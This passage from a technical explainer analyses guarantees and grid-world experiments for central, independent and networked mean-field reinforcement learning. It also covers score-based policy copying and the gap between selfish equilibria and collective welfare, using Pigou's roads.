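The constant c measures how strongly existing differences between policies affect the next update. If c is below 1, old differences fade, divergence stays limited, and a is zero. If c is above 1, the bound on divergence grows like c^K over K policy updates, and each agent must collect enough extra samples to offset this growth.

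The number of policy updates is K = log(8/ε) / log(1/L), where L is the factor by which one exact update shrinks the distance to equilibrium. The growth factor c^K is therefore a power of 1/ε. The required number of samples rises with its square, which gives

a = 2 log c / log(1/L)

With L = 0.9 and c = 1.1, a is about 1.8, and halving ε takes 14 times as many samples. With c = 1.5, it takes about 830 times as many. A modest tendency for differences to grow can make the guarantee for independent learning useless in practice. However, Yardim and colleagues note that the gap may come from their method of proof. They did not prove that independent learners need the extra samples.

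### What the guarantees assume

Both results rely on four main assumptions:

- Rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the mean field, so a small shift in the population cannot cause a sudden jump.
- Under any fixed policy, the population settles into one distribution, wherever the agents start.
- Every policy keeps trying every action in every state with at least some minimum probability.
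- Within a fixed time, every agent has at least some minimum chance of reaching any state.

The theoretical algorithm's bonus for random policies also has to be large enough that every exact policy update brings the agents closer to equilibrium. This ensures that the game with the bonus has only one equilibrium, but that equilibrium can differ from that of the original game.

Yardim and colleagues guarantee the second assumption through a strict condition on three constants, K_s/2 + K_a/2 + K_μ < 1. These measure how much the distribution of an agent's next state can change with its current state, its action and the mean field. On a grid where every move succeeds, two robots in different cells that both stay put remain in different cells. K_s is therefore 2, its maximum value, so the sum is at least 1 and the condition fails. A population on such a grid may still settle, but the proof does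 not cover it. Benjamin did not check the condition for the grid experiments, but reports that some runs reached a stable distribution.

### Where networked learning falls between the two

Benjamin and Abate extended the proof to networked agents. Each policy update multiplies the distance to equilibrium by L, then adds an estimation error and a penalty proportional to the current divergence. After K updates, the expected distance is at most

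2L^K + χ/(1 − L) + ξ Σ L^(K−k−1) E[Δ_k]

where the sum runs over updates k = 1 to K − 1, and χ and ξ are constants. The starting distance is at most 2, and its effect fades as K grows. The middle term is the accumulated estimation error. The last term adds up the penalties for divergence, with less weight on older ones. If L = 0.9, a penalty from ten updates ago has shrunk to 35% of its original size.

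The three architectures differ only in the last term. Under central-agent learning, everyone has the same policy and Δ is zero. Independent agents keep all their differences. When networked agents adopt policies from their neighbours, some policies disappear, so expected divergence is no higher than under independent learning. The upper bounds therefore have the order

central-agent ≤ networked ≤ independent

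The proof assumes that scores are unrelated to how good a policy is. The scores could be random numbers or identification numbers, as long as no two agents have the same one. If agents ignore the scores and choose among the policies they receive with equal probability, Benjamin and Abate prove only a guarantee as good as the one for independent learning.

### How much one communication round helps

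The networked bound moves from the independent bound towards the central one as the number of communication rounds, C, increases. In a fixed, connected network of diameter d, with a temperature close to zero, the share of the original divergence that remains is approximately

(1 − 1/d)^C  if C < d, and 0 if C ≥ d

For a network of diameter 10, the share of divergence that remains is 0.90 after one round, 0.59 after five and 0.39 after nine. It is zero after ten, because by then the highest score has reached every agent. In the 15-by-20 grid of robots described earlier, which has a diameter of 33, one round removes only 3% of the divergence.

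The result that agents agree after d rounds is exact, but the formula gives only rough estimates of the number of different policies before then. It assumes that this number falls by a fraction 1/d in each round. For the earlier example of five robots in a line, where the diameter is 4, the formula predicts 3.75, 2.8 and 2.1 policies after the first three rounds. The actual numbers were 3, 2 and 2.

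The derivation then assumes that divergence falls in proportion to the number of policies, although divergence also depends on how different the policies are and how many agents use each one. A single round can increase it. Suppose four robots in a line of five drive north with probability 0.5, and the middle one with probability 0.9. If the middle robot has the highest score, both its neighbours copy it. Measured from a robot at the end of the line, divergence rises from 0.8 to 2.4, although there are still only two policies. The theorem on the order of the bounds avoids this problem because it concerns expected divergence and assumes that scores are unrelated to the policies.

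If the links change over time, Benjamin and Abate replace d with the average diameter of the combined networks multiplied by the average number of rounds needed to connect everyone. At higher temperatures, the population approaches agreement, but there is no fixed number of rounds by which it gets there.

The order of the upper bounds does not prove that actual performance follows the same order. A train that is never more than an hour late may still arrive before one that is never more than ten minutes late. The bounds also leave out any benefit from preferring better policies, since the scores in the proof carry no information about quality.

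### Two games on a grid

Benjamin and Abate compared actual performance by placing 250 agents on grids of 8×8 and 16×16 cells. At each step, an agent could stay or move one cell in one of four directions, and it observed only its own position. Networked agents had one communication round per iteration and could reach everyone within a broadcast radius, which the researchers varied from 0.2 to 1.0 times the grid's diagonal. At 1.0, every agent could reach every other, so the network's diameter was 1.

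In the "cluster" game, agents earn more when more of the population is in their cell, but they aren't given a place to gather. The reward is the logarithm of the share of agents in the cell, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An agent alone in its cell gets 0, an agent whose cell holds half of the population gets 0.87, and every agent gets 1 if they are all in the same cell. If the agents spread evenly over the small grid, each gets about 0.25.

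In the "target agreement" game, the four corners are targets. An agent that shares a target with others receives the share of the population there. An agent alone at a target, or anywhere else on the grid, receives −1. These rewards are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1 as well. To do well, the agents have to agree on one corner.

Both games reward agents for doing what the others do, which favours any architecture that spreads one policy. The theory assumes a single equilibrium, but both games have several equally good solutions, with 64 in "cluster" on the small grid and four in "target agreement". The experiments used no bonus for randomness, so nothing ruled out the extra equilibria. Benjamin and Abate suggest that networked and central agents may have done better because they could coordinate on one of these solutions. This differs from the mechanism in the proof, where divergence matters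 because it biases Q-values.

### Why nobody learned without a replay buffer

Without the replay buffer, no architecture noticeably improved its return in 400 iterations. This test used five runs per setting instead of ten.

The experimental settings explain much of this. Each iteration began by resetting every Q-value to 10, the maximum for rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update could lower an entry by at most 0.1. The small grid has 64 cells and five actions, so its table has 320 entries, and an iteration with 500 experiences updated each entry only 1.6 times on average. Most values therefore stayed close to 10. With η = 0.01, raising one action's value by 0.1 above the others changes its probability by less than 0.001.

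With the buffer, each agent went through the same 500 experiences 100 times, which raised the average to 156 updates per entry. Repetition also carries information back to earlier steps, since an agent three steps from a crowd can learn the value of heading there only after the values of the cells in between have changed.

The test shows that 500 single-use experiences per iteration are too few, not that the theoretical algorithm would fail with the settings its proof requires. Those settings would make learning far slower. Even with the most favourable constants possible on an 8×8 grid, the proof's formula gives an initial learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, at which an entry would need about 20 million updates to move halfway to a fixed target.

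The guarantees do not cover learning with a buffer, but Benjamin expects the architectures to rank in the same order, because policy divergence still biases the Q-values and communication still reduces that divergence. This expectation is reasonable but unproved.

### Results with the buffer

On the small grid, networked agents in the "cluster" game did much better than independent ones, which hardly seemed to learn. With every radius except the smallest, the networked agents matched the central-agent population and sometimes did better. In "target agreement", networked agents also earned much higher returns than independent ones.

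On the larger grid, networked agents in "cluster" again performed about as well as the central-agent population at every radius and earned far more than independent agents. In "target agreement", networked agents clearly outperformed independent ones only at the two largest radii, 0.8 and 1.0. At smaller radii, networked and independent agents did about equally well.

Benjamin and Abate attribute the larger differences between radii to the lower density of agents, but this may not be the whole explanation. The radius is a fraction of the grid's diagonal, so agents spread at random have roughly the same share of the population within range on both grids. The larger grid also left agents with less data for each Q-value. Each iteration supplied 1,000 experiences for a table of 1,280 entries, or about 0.8 per entry.

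The error bars in the plots extend two standard deviations on either side of the average, so they show how much individual runs varied. Bars showing two standard errors of the average over ten runs would be about a third as wide. Overlapping bars therefore do not rule out a real difference, but with only ten runs, the closer comparisons between networked and central agents remain uncertain.

Networked agents' advantage over independent ones also depended on how agents chose between policies. In the main experiments, the temperature, which controls how random that choice is, started close to zero and rose tenfold every ten iterations. Agents therefore strongly preferred high-scoring policies early on and chose more randomly later, so that lucky scores would not disrupt a good solution. With the temperature fixed at 100, networked agents no longer beat independent ones in "target agreement",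 and they fell behind the central-agent population in "cluster".

Scores in these games lie between 0 and 10. At a temperature of 100, a policy with the best possible score is therefore only about 10% more likely to be adopted than one with the worst possible score. This is close to random adoption, which the theory does not guarantee will improve on independent learning.

### Low exploitability without learning

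Independent agents sometimes had exploitability as low as that of the other architectures, even though their returns did not improve. In "cluster", when agents wander evenly over the small grid, each cell holds about four of them. An agent that changes its policy alone gains almost nothing, because there is no crowd to join. Exploitability is therefore close to zero, although every agent earns only about a quarter of the maximum reward.

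Once 100 agents gather in one cell, the reward there is 0.83, and an agent still elsewhere can gain a lot by joining them. Exploitability therefore rises as the population begins to learn and falls when the remaining agents arrive. Halfway through training, a learning population can look worse on this measure than one that is not learning.

Benjamin and Abate's method of measuring exploitability adds to the problem. They could not compute the best possible deviation, so they froze every agent's policy except one and let that agent improve its policy 40 times. They compared its best return with the average return of the others. The deviating agent learned independently, the method that made the least progress in these games. If it missed a better policy, measured exploitability was too low. Average return is therefore the more informative measure here.

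### What the mean field leaves out

Because the theory assumes identical agents, it treats every difference between their policies as an error. But differences can be useful even among identical robots. If two robots at the same station have to cover two different corners, and each chooses at random using the same policy, they succeed at most half the time.

Such random errors matter less in a large population. If 300 robots each toss a coin to choose between the bridge and the road, the share on the bridge typically differs from 50% by about 2.9 percentage points. With 30,000 robots, it differs by about 0.29 points. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many agents.

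The rate alone does not determine how large the error is for a particular fleet. In the Q-value bound of Yardim and colleagues, the factor multiplying 1/√N contains the cube of the chance of reaching a given state. On an 8×8 grid, that chance is at most 1/64 for the least likely cell. If the constant for how fast rewards change with the mean field is 1, the factor exceeds 10¹⁰ even with favourable values for everything else. No Q-value in the experiments can exceed 10, so the bound is too loose to be useful for 250 agents. The actual error may be small, but only experiments can show that.

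In some games, the smoothness constant also grows with the population, which makes the proven bound worse. Benjamin notes that in the "cluster" game, one extra agent makes a big difference in a nearly empty cell, so the constant grows roughly in proportion to N.

The experiments tested only part of the mean-field model. Other agents affected an agent's rewards but never its movement. In a real fleet, a crowded street would also change how long a robot takes to reach the next corner.

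*When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) shows that having many identical agents is not enough to make the problem easy. It proves that without the stronger assumptions, when rewards and transitions are only smooth, the mean-field solution can be a poor approximation of the finite game. Finding that solution can also be PPAD-complete, like finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game.

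## When choosing among many updates beats a central learner

The bounds for tabular learning favour central-agent learning because a population that shares one policy has no policy divergence. However, the bounds do not account for differences in quality between agents' updates. A central-agent population copies one arbitrary agent's update, whatever its quality, while networked agents try out their updates and prefer those with high scores. When Benjamin and Abate replaced the tables with neural networks in their 2026 paper, networked populations usually earned more than central-agent ones.

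### Why updates vary in quality

A table for a 100×100 grid with five actions has 50,000 entries. In the experiments, an agent collected only 50 experiences per iteration, so it visited at most about half a percent of the cells. A neural network can still learn from so little data because it receives the agent's row and column as separate inputs, so an experience in one cell also changes the estimates for other cells in the same row or column. These changes can make estimates across the grid more accurate or less accurate.

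As in the tabular experiments, the agents' updates differ because the agents learn from different samples. The neural networks also start with different random parameters and train on random batches of 32 experiences. Benjamin and Abate suggest that greater variation in the quality of the updates may explain why communication helped more with neural networks than with tables.

### The theorem

Let V(π) be the expected return when the whole population follows policy π. Let π_net be the policy that a networked population agrees on at the end of an iteration, and π_cent the one that the central agent sends to everyone. The theorem in the 2026 paper is

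E[ V(π_net) ] > E[ V(π_cent) ]

The paper states the first two of the following assumptions, and Benjamin adds the third in the thesis:

- **Consensus:** after the communication rounds, all networked agents have the same policy.
- **Correct order:** one policy has a higher score than another exactly when it would also earn more if the whole population followed it.
- **Accurate estimates:** networked agents know the true mean field, as the central-agent population does. This matters only if policies depend on the mean field.

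The proof starts after all N agents have updated their policies independently, which gives N candidates. The central agent's policy is an arbitrary one of these, so its expected score is the average of the N scores. Networked agents are more likely to adopt candidates with higher scores, so the policy they agree on has an above-average expected score. With a temperature close to zero, they agree on the policy with the highest score. Because the scores rank the policies correctly, favouring high scores also favours high returns.

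The theorem compares the two architectures over one iteration, starting from the same candidates. It does not give the size of the advantage or guarantee that either population converges. The strict inequality also requires the candidates to differ in quality, since otherwise the two sides are equal. In an earlier version of the paper, Benjamin and Abate called their assumptions strong and noted that networked agents may not always perform better because the assumptions do not always hold.

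### The best of 250 updates

Suppose 250 robots update their policies independently, and the true returns of the new policies are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A policy picked at random has an expected return of 5. Picking the best of the 250 could raise this by about 1.4, to 6.4, because the best policy is on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean.

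The robots can find the best policy only if their scores are accurate. If scores and returns both follow normal distributions and have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from choosing the highest score is

gain = ρ × σ × m

where σ is the standard deviation of the true returns and m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain falls from 2.8 standard deviations to about 0.85, and the expected return is 5.4. If the policies do not vary in quality, σ is zero and there is no gain, however many robots take part.

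| Updates compared | Gain with perfect scores, in standard deviations | Gain with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 250 | 2.82 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 0.91 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few dozen comparisons, so an agent does not need to hear from the whole population. On a square grid, a broadcast radius of 0.2 times the diagonal covers about a fifth of the area on average, so an agent in a randomly scattered population of 500 would have about 100 others in range. Choosing the best of 100 policies gives more than 80% of the gain from choosing the best of 500. This helps explain why a single communication round can be enough to outperform a central agent, even though it rarely produces the consensus that the theorem assumes.

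### What the scores measure

In the experiments, agents tried their new policies for 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, those steps carry 88% of the total weight of all future rewards, so the trial leaves out little of the return from the agent's starting point. But the score depends heavily on where the agent starts. In the "target agreement" game on the 100×100 grid, an agent can reach a corner during the trial from only about 8% of the cells. An agent that starts anywhere else gets the lowest possible score, even if its policy leads straight to the right corner.

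Another problem is that agents earn their scores while the rest of the population follows many different policies, whereas V(π) is the return when everyone follows π. Longer trials would not solve this. In the bridge example, suppose a third of the robots always take the bridge, a third always take the road and a third toss a coin. On average, half the fleet then uses the bridge, so crossing it takes 10 minutes.

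| Policy | Trip time in the mixed fleet | Trip time if every robot follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the bridge | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Toss a coin | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Always take the road | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

The bridge policy has the best score, so a networked fleet with a temperature close to zero would adopt it, and every trip would take 20 minutes. A central agent that picked one of the three policies at random and spread it to the whole fleet would do better, with an expected trip of 18.3 minutes. The scores in this example contain no errors, but they rank the policies in the wrong order for a fleet in which every vehicle follows the same policy.

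The problem is less serious when agents benefit from doing the same thing. In "target agreement", the four corners are equally good, so choosing the one with a crowd does no harm. Choosing it could do harm if another corner were better but empty, because a policy of going there would score badly until enough agents adopted it.

In a later proof for cooperative tasks, Benjamin handles this difference by adding assumptions. One is that a policy's return has two parts, one that it earns regardless of what the other agents do and one that depends on how many agents use the same policy. If every agent tests a different policy, the second part is the same for all of them, so their scores reflect the first part.

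### Five games on larger grids

The experiments with neural networks used 500 agents, 100 iterations and ten runs per setting. Networked agents had one communication round per iteration, and Benjamin and Abate tested several broadcast radii, the largest of which covered the whole grid. They repeated the "cluster" and "target agreement" games on grids of 50×50 and 100×100 cells and added three new games:

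- In "disperse", agents earn more in less crowded cells, but only if they stand still. An agent that moves receives a penalty.
- In "push object", an object is most likely to move away from the side with the most agents. Agents earn more when they are close to the object and when the object is close to the edge of the grid, so they have to agree on which side to push from.
- In "evade shark in shoal", a shark moves towards the most crowded cell at every step, except for a 1% chance of a random move. Agents earn more when they are far from the shark and when they are close together, so the shoal has to keep moving without breaking up.

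"Disperse" used the 100×100 grid. The other two new games used a 10×10 grid because their policies also took the mean field as an input, which has one number per cell.

| Game | Grid | Returns of networked agents compared with the central-agent population |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement | 50×50 and 100×100 | Much higher at every radius; the central-agent population hardly improved |
| Cluster | 100×100 | Higher at every radius |
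| Cluster | 50×50 | Higher except at the smallest radii |
| Disperse | 100×100 | Higher at every radius |
| Push object | 10×10 | Apparently higher; the central-agent population hardly improved |
| Evade shark in shoal | 10×10 | About the same |

Networked agents also did much better than independent ones in all five games. Benjamin and Abate plot the returns and describe the differences without giving numerical margins. Exploitability was again a poor guide, and some estimates were negative, which is impossible for exact values.

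The advantage was smallest where the theory would predict. In the smaller "cluster" game, only agents with a small radius, which compare fewer policies and are less likely to reach consensus, failed to beat the central agent. The earlier version of the paper reported the same exception for "push object". In the tabular experiments, where updates probably varied less, central-agent populations had generally done as well as networked ones. The central-agent population did worse on the 100×100 grid than on the 50×50 grid, while the networked populations did not.

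### Why the central agent hardly learned

In "target agreement", an agent receives more than the minimum reward only when it shares a corner with another agent. If 500 agents are scattered at random over the 100×100 grid, each has a 4 in 10,000 chance of being at a corner at any step. An agent at a corner has about a 5% chance of sharing it, so each agent earns more than the minimum about once in 50,000 steps.

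The central agent collects only 5,000 experiences in 100 iterations, so it would probably never see a reward. The whole population collects 2.5 million, and about 50 of those would include a reward. This estimate is rough, because real agents do not keep moving at random. But it suggests that a networked population is more likely to succeed partly because hundreds of learners are searching for a reward. Once a few of them find one, the others can copy their policies.

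The experimental settings also favoured selection. Benjamin and Abate chose small amounts of experience, training and evaluation to show that their method worked under poor conditions. With less data, updates are likely to vary more, which makes choosing between them more valuable and an arbitrary agent's update less reliable. The experiments do not show how much of the advantage would remain if each agent collected 5,000 experiences per iteration instead of 50.

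"Disperse" is the only one of the five games that does not reward agents for doing the same thing, but it is still a weak test of whether scores from a mixed population are misleading, because it has 20 cells for every agent. If the agents start at random positions, about 95% of them already have a cell to themselves and mostly have to learn to stand still. Standing still works equally well whether one agent does it or all of them do.

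In the two games on the small grid, independent agents could not see the others, so they lacked information that networked agents had. Benjamin and Abate repeated these games with the true mean field as an input, and the results hardly changed. Only networked agents with small radii in "push object" did slightly better than they had with their own estimates. This suggests that networked agents outperformed independent agents mainly because they exchanged policies, not because they knew more about where the others were.

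### How strongly to prefer high scores

As in the tabular experiments, the temperature rose during training, this time steadily from 0.001 to 1 over the 100 iterations. By the end, an agent was only about 10% more likely to adopt one policy than another that scored 0.1 lower.

The rise protects against lucky scores, which matter more as the policies improve. Suppose luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. If the true returns also have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between scores and returns is 0.71, and choosing the best of 250 scores raises the expected return by about 2. Later in training, the policies are more alike. If the standard deviation of their returns falls to 0.1 while the noise stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.10, and choosing the best score raises the expected return by only 0.03.

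Benjamin tested a fixed temperature of almost zero in six cooperative tasks on a 20×20 grid, with five runs each. Networked agents still did better than the other architectures in every task except "cluster", but they generally earned less than with the rising temperature, and their results varied more. Benjamin attributes this mainly to unreliable scores late in training. A temperature close to zero also pushes the population towards a single policy, which may have further reduced returns in the four tasks where agents have to spread out.

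Benjamin and Abate compare their method to distributed evolutionary algorithms. In one form of evolutionary robotics, robots broadcast their controller parameters with a fitness score, and other robots are more likely to copy parameters with high scores. Random mutations then create new variants. In the networked algorithm, the variants come from reinforcement learning, so most changes are attempts at improvement, and the temperature sets the strength of selection. Benjamin and Abate also mention population-based training, in which many neural networks train in parallel and weaker ones copy stronger ones.

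### One learner against five hundred

The central agent in these experiments is a weak baseline. In each iteration, it learns only from its own 50 experiences, and the 24,950 from the other 499 agents go unused. A networked population uses all 25,000 and does 500 times as much training, although its agents train in parallel. Having the central agent learn only from its own experiences is the usual design in mean-field research, but a central learner could do more, such as training a central critic.

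Comparing by iteration also slightly favours the network, because its iterations are longer. A networked iteration has 50 steps of experience, 20 of evaluation and one of communication, while central-agent learning, as the paper defines it, needs only the 50 steps of experience. A central-agent population could therefore complete 142 iterations in the time a networked population takes for 100.

Independent agents had as much data and computation as networked agents but hardly learned, so more data and computation do not explain the networked agents' whole advantage. This comparison is good evidence that exchanging policies helps. The comparison with the central agent is harder to interpret because it changes both the number of learners and how policies spread.

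A fairer central learner would let every agent update its own policy, then collect the scores and send the best policy to everyone. Under the theorem, a network has no advantage over this design. If every agent can reach every other and the temperature is close to zero, one communication round produces the same result. A network with fewer links needs more rounds to match it.

Alternatively, the centre could pool the experience of all 500 agents and train one policy on it. This would need less communication than the network does. An experience on the grid consists of about six numbers: the agent's old and new positions, its action and its reward. If each agent sent 50 experiences, the centre would receive about 150,000 numbers in total and then send out one policy. In the network, an agent with 100 neighbours receives about 4.3 million numbers in one communication round, because the neural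 network for the 100×100 grid has about 43,000 parameters. Neither the 2026 paper nor the thesis reports results for a centre that pools experience or picks the best update.

A centre could also organise better tests. In the example with 250 robots and a correlation of 0.3, each robot tests a different policy once. Suppose the centre instead chose 25 of the policies at random and had ten robots test each one. If luck affects each robot's score independently, averaging the ten scores raises the correlation to about 0.7. The best of the 25 policies then has an expected gain of 1.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 for the best of 250. Networked robots could run the same tests, but they would first have to agree on which policies to test and who tests each one.

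## What the population earns: individual interest and collective welfare

Choosing among many updates helps only if a high score reflects what the operator wants. In the bridge example, the policy with the best score made every trip longer once the whole fleet copied it. The problem was each robot's objective, which is a separate choice from who computes the updates. A central learner can compute a selfish policy for everyone, and agents that learn separately can all pursue a common reward.

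| | Each agent maximises its own reward | Agents maximise a common or average reward |
|---|---|---|
| **One party computes the updates** | Central-agent learning in a mean-field game | Central-agent learning in mean-field control |
| **Each agent computes its own updates** | Independent or networked learning in a mean-field game | Independent learners in the climbing game; networked learning in mean-field control |

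The designer sets the objective through the reward function. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), for example, the reward determines whether vehicles try to shorten their own trips or to delay other drivers. A comparison that changes both the objective and the architecture cannot show which one caused the difference in results.

### Pigou's two roads

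The choice between the bridge and the road is a version of a standard example from the economist Arthur Pigou. Drivers can take a wide road, which always costs 1, or a narrow road, which costs x, the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road never costs more than the wide one, so selfish drivers all take it and each pays 1. If only a share x of them took it, the average cost would be

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

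This is lowest when x is one half, where the average cost is 0.75.

Faster learning does not close this gap. If drivers start by tossing a coin to choose a route, their average cost rises from 0.75 on the first day to 1 as they learn, while exploitability falls from 0.25 to zero. A method that finds the equilibrium in ten days therefore makes drivers worse off sooner than one that takes a hundred.

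Changing the drivers' objective closes the gap between individual interest and collective welfare. Suppose 500 of 1,000 drivers use the narrow road. One more driver adds 0.001 to the travel time of each, a total delay of 0.5 that economists call an externality. A selfish driver ignores this delay and compares a travel time of about 0.5 on the narrow road with 1 on the other. A driver who adds the delay to their own travel time gets a total of 1 for either road and has no reason to switch.

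Drivers can also give the externality too much weight. If they multiply it by β, they stop moving to the narrow road once (1 + β)x = 1.

| Weight β on others' delay | Share on the narrow road | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.81 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.91 |

With a very large population, the first row gives the solution of the mean-field game, and the row with β = 1 gives the solution of the control problem. Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, measure such gaps by dividing the cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest cost a central planner could achieve. For Pigou's roads, this ratio is 1/0.75, or 4/3. The paper calculates the ratio exactly for a class of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the gap to disappear.

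This ratio uses the worst equilibrium, so it covers two kinds of loss. On Pigou's roads, the only equilibrium is a bad one. In other games, a good equilibrium exists, but the population may settle on a worse one.

### Choosing between equilibria

The gathering games "cluster" and "target agreement" belong to the second kind. Everyone does best when the whole population meets in one place. That outcome is an equilibrium, but so are many worse ones. Benjamin describes three ways in which a population can miss the best outcome.

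A crowd may never reach critical mass, so the agents keep wandering. Benjamin thinks this usually happened to the independent agents.

The population may also split into separate clusters. In "cluster", each member of a group of n agents out of 250 earns log n / log 250 per step. Suppose 245 agents have gathered in one corner and five in the opposite corner, 14 moves away. Each of the five earns only 0.29 per step, while the others earn almost 1. With γ = 0.9, staying gives each of the five a discounted total of 2.9. An agent that leaves alone earns nothing on the way, so its total is only 2.6 and it stays. If all five left together, they would keep earning 0.29 during the trip, and each would receive 4.5. The split is a Nash equilibrium because no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Agents that have stopped exploring may not discover that the larger group exists.

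Finally, the population may oscillate between two or more meeting places. Benjamin suggests this is why central-agent populations did not always reach the maximum return. All the agents follow the same policy, but the next update comes from an arbitrary agent's experience and may send them elsewhere.

Copying policies helps with all three problems. If 30 agents have gathered in one corner and 20 in another, the policies that lead to the larger group tend to score higher and spread, so a small early lead can grow into a critical mass. Messages can also cross the grid without any agent travelling, so if the five agents in the far corner receive a policy from the larger group, they can all adopt it in the same round and leave together. Spreading high-scoring policies also makes the population less likely to abandon a good meeting place because of one bad update.

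The tabular experiments fit this explanation. In "target agreement" on the small grid, networked agents with the smallest broadcast radius ended with about the same exploitability as independent agents but a higher return. Runs with different random seeds also settled in different corners.

In "cluster", any cell would have served as the meeting point, but populations usually gathered in a corner. Three of the five actions leave an agent in place there, so an agent moving at random stays in a corner for 2.5 steps on average, compared with 1.25 in the middle of the grid. A crowd that forms in a corner by chance therefore takes longer to break up, which gives agents more time to learn from it. Benjamin uses the same three actions to explain the result, but says they cause agents moving at random to drift into corners. This cannot be quite right, because agents also enter corners less often,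 and with equal action probabilities they spend the same total time in every cell.

### Copying in cooperative tasks

In mean-field control, the agents train on the population's average reward, which networked agents estimate from their neighbours' messages. This makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions helped. In a population of 500, an agent that raises its own reward by 1 raises the average by only 0.002. It may take a bad action just when the others do well, and then learn to repeat it. Benjamin and Abate argue that scoring policies by the agents' own returns filters out many of the updates that gave an agent credit for other agents' success.

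Their theorems use the two-part return described earlier, which for agent i has the form

V_i = h( b(π_i), f(n_i) )

Here b(π_i) is the quality of the policy regardless of how many agents use it, and n_i is the number of agents following exactly the same policy. The function h increases with both inputs. The function f increases with n_i in gathering tasks, because agents benefit from doing the same thing, and decreases with n_i in spreading tasks.

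All three theorems assume that the updated policies all differ at first and that their scores rank them correctly. They compare expected returns after a single iteration:

- **Networked and central-agent learning, in both kinds of task:** if the networked agents end up with one policy, its expected welfare is higher than that of the central agent's policy. The argument is the same as for mean-field games, because f is equal when both populations share a single policy.
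- **Networked and independent learning, in gathering tasks:** a single communication round raises the average return, because it improves the quality of the policies and makes more agents follow the same one.
- **Networked and independent learning, in spreading tasks:** a single round raises the average return if any gain in quality outweighs the loss of diversity.

In the thesis, Benjamin weakens "higher" to "at least as high".

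The extra condition for spreading tasks is easiest to see in "target coverage", in which agents should divide themselves evenly among the four corners. Before rescaling, an agent that stands still in a corner receives −log s, where s is the share of the population there, and every other agent receives −1. The corner reward is 0 if everyone is in the same corner and 1.39 if the agents are evenly divided. For a wandering population, copying a policy that leads to one corner raises the reward from −1 to 0, even if every agent ends up there. Once all the agents stand in corners, further copying can only change how they are divided.

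Pigou's roads do not fit these definitions. If every driver follows a slightly different policy, f is the same for everyone, so under the definitions a driver's return depends only on its own policy. But travel time on the narrow road depends on how many drivers take it, whether or not their policies are identical. The theorems therefore do not rule out the failure in the bridge example.

### Six tasks with 500 agents

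Benjamin and Abate tested the architectures with 500 agents on a 20×20 grid. Each setting had five runs of 150 iterations. In every iteration, agents collected 20 steps of experience, and networked agents also tested their new policies for 20 steps and had one communication round. Two of the tasks reward gathering: "cluster" and "target selection", which is "target agreement" under another name. The other four reward spreading out, and they penalise any agent that moves:

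- In "disperse", agents should stand in the least crowded cells.
- In "target coverage", they should divide themselves evenly among the four corners.
- In "beach bar", they should stand close to the centre of the grid but avoid crowds.
- In "shape formation", they should spread around a ring at a distance of 3 from a central point.

Networked agents earned more than independent ones in all six tasks and at every broadcast radius. The independent agents hardly improved. In the four spreading tasks, networked agents also earned more than the central-agent population at every radius. In the two gathering tasks, networked agents did at least as well as the central-agent population at radii of 0.8 and 1.0 times the grid's diagonal, but worse at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

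The distance between the corners may explain this division. Neighbouring corners are 19 cells apart, about 0.7 of the diagonal. Agents with a radius of 0.6 or less therefore cannot reach a group in another corner directly, and they cannot relay messages in a single communication round, so if several groups form, they can remain separate. With a radius of 0.8, messages reach the neighbouring corners, and with 1.0 they reach the whole grid.

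The central-agent population hardly improved in the spreading tasks, and in "shape formation" it did even worse than the independent agents. Sharing a policy is not the main obstacle, since 500 agents scattered at random in "disperse" earn about 93% of the best possible reward, before rescaling, if they all stand still. The central learner did not reliably learn even this simple policy. As in the earlier experiments, it was a weak baseline, with only 3,000 steps of experience over a run, compared with 1.5 million for the networked population.

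### When copying removes useful differences

The networked populations quickly learned to stand still in suitable places. After that, agents with smaller broadcast radii appeared to do better in "target coverage" than those with larger ones, although the differences may not be significant with only five runs.

Suppose 200 of the 500 agents stand in one corner and 100 stand in each of the other three. Agents in the crowded corner receive 0.92 per step and the rest receive 1.61, so policies that lead to a less crowded corner score higher. A few agents in the crowded corner should copy those policies. But if all 500 agents copy a policy that leads to the same corner, they all receive 0. As on the bridge, the policy scores well only while few agents use it.

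A short radius limits this damage because agents in one corner cannot copy those in another. Benjamin and Abate point out that agents need different policies because the population is finite. In the infinite population of mean-field control, a single policy can produce the best distribution, for instance by sending agents to corners at random or according to where they start. An operator who wants one policy for a much larger fleet may therefore prefer that the agents agree on a policy, while one who will deploy the same 500 agents may want to keep some diversity.

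More communication rounds made agents' policies more alike. With ten rounds instead of one, agents with small radii did almost as well as those with large radii in the gathering tasks, though their results varied more. All the networked populations now beat the central agent in "target selection". But returns fell slightly in "target coverage" for radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and fell in "shape formation" for a radius of 0.2.

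Increasing the number of rounds to 50 changed little, and most differences were within the margin of error. Returns fell slightly in "disperse" with a radius of 1.0, and in "beach bar" with radii of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0. Extra rounds can lower returns even at a radius of 1.0, where every message reaches the whole population in one round, because agents choose partly at random and can keep replacing each other's policies in later rounds. If they chose entirely at random, about 316 of the 500 policies would remain after one round, about 80 after ten and about 20 after 50.

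Even with 50 rounds, networked agents at every radius beat independent agents in all six tasks, and beat the central agent in every task except "cluster". Most of the benefit came from the first round.

### Why these tasks do not test conflicts of interest

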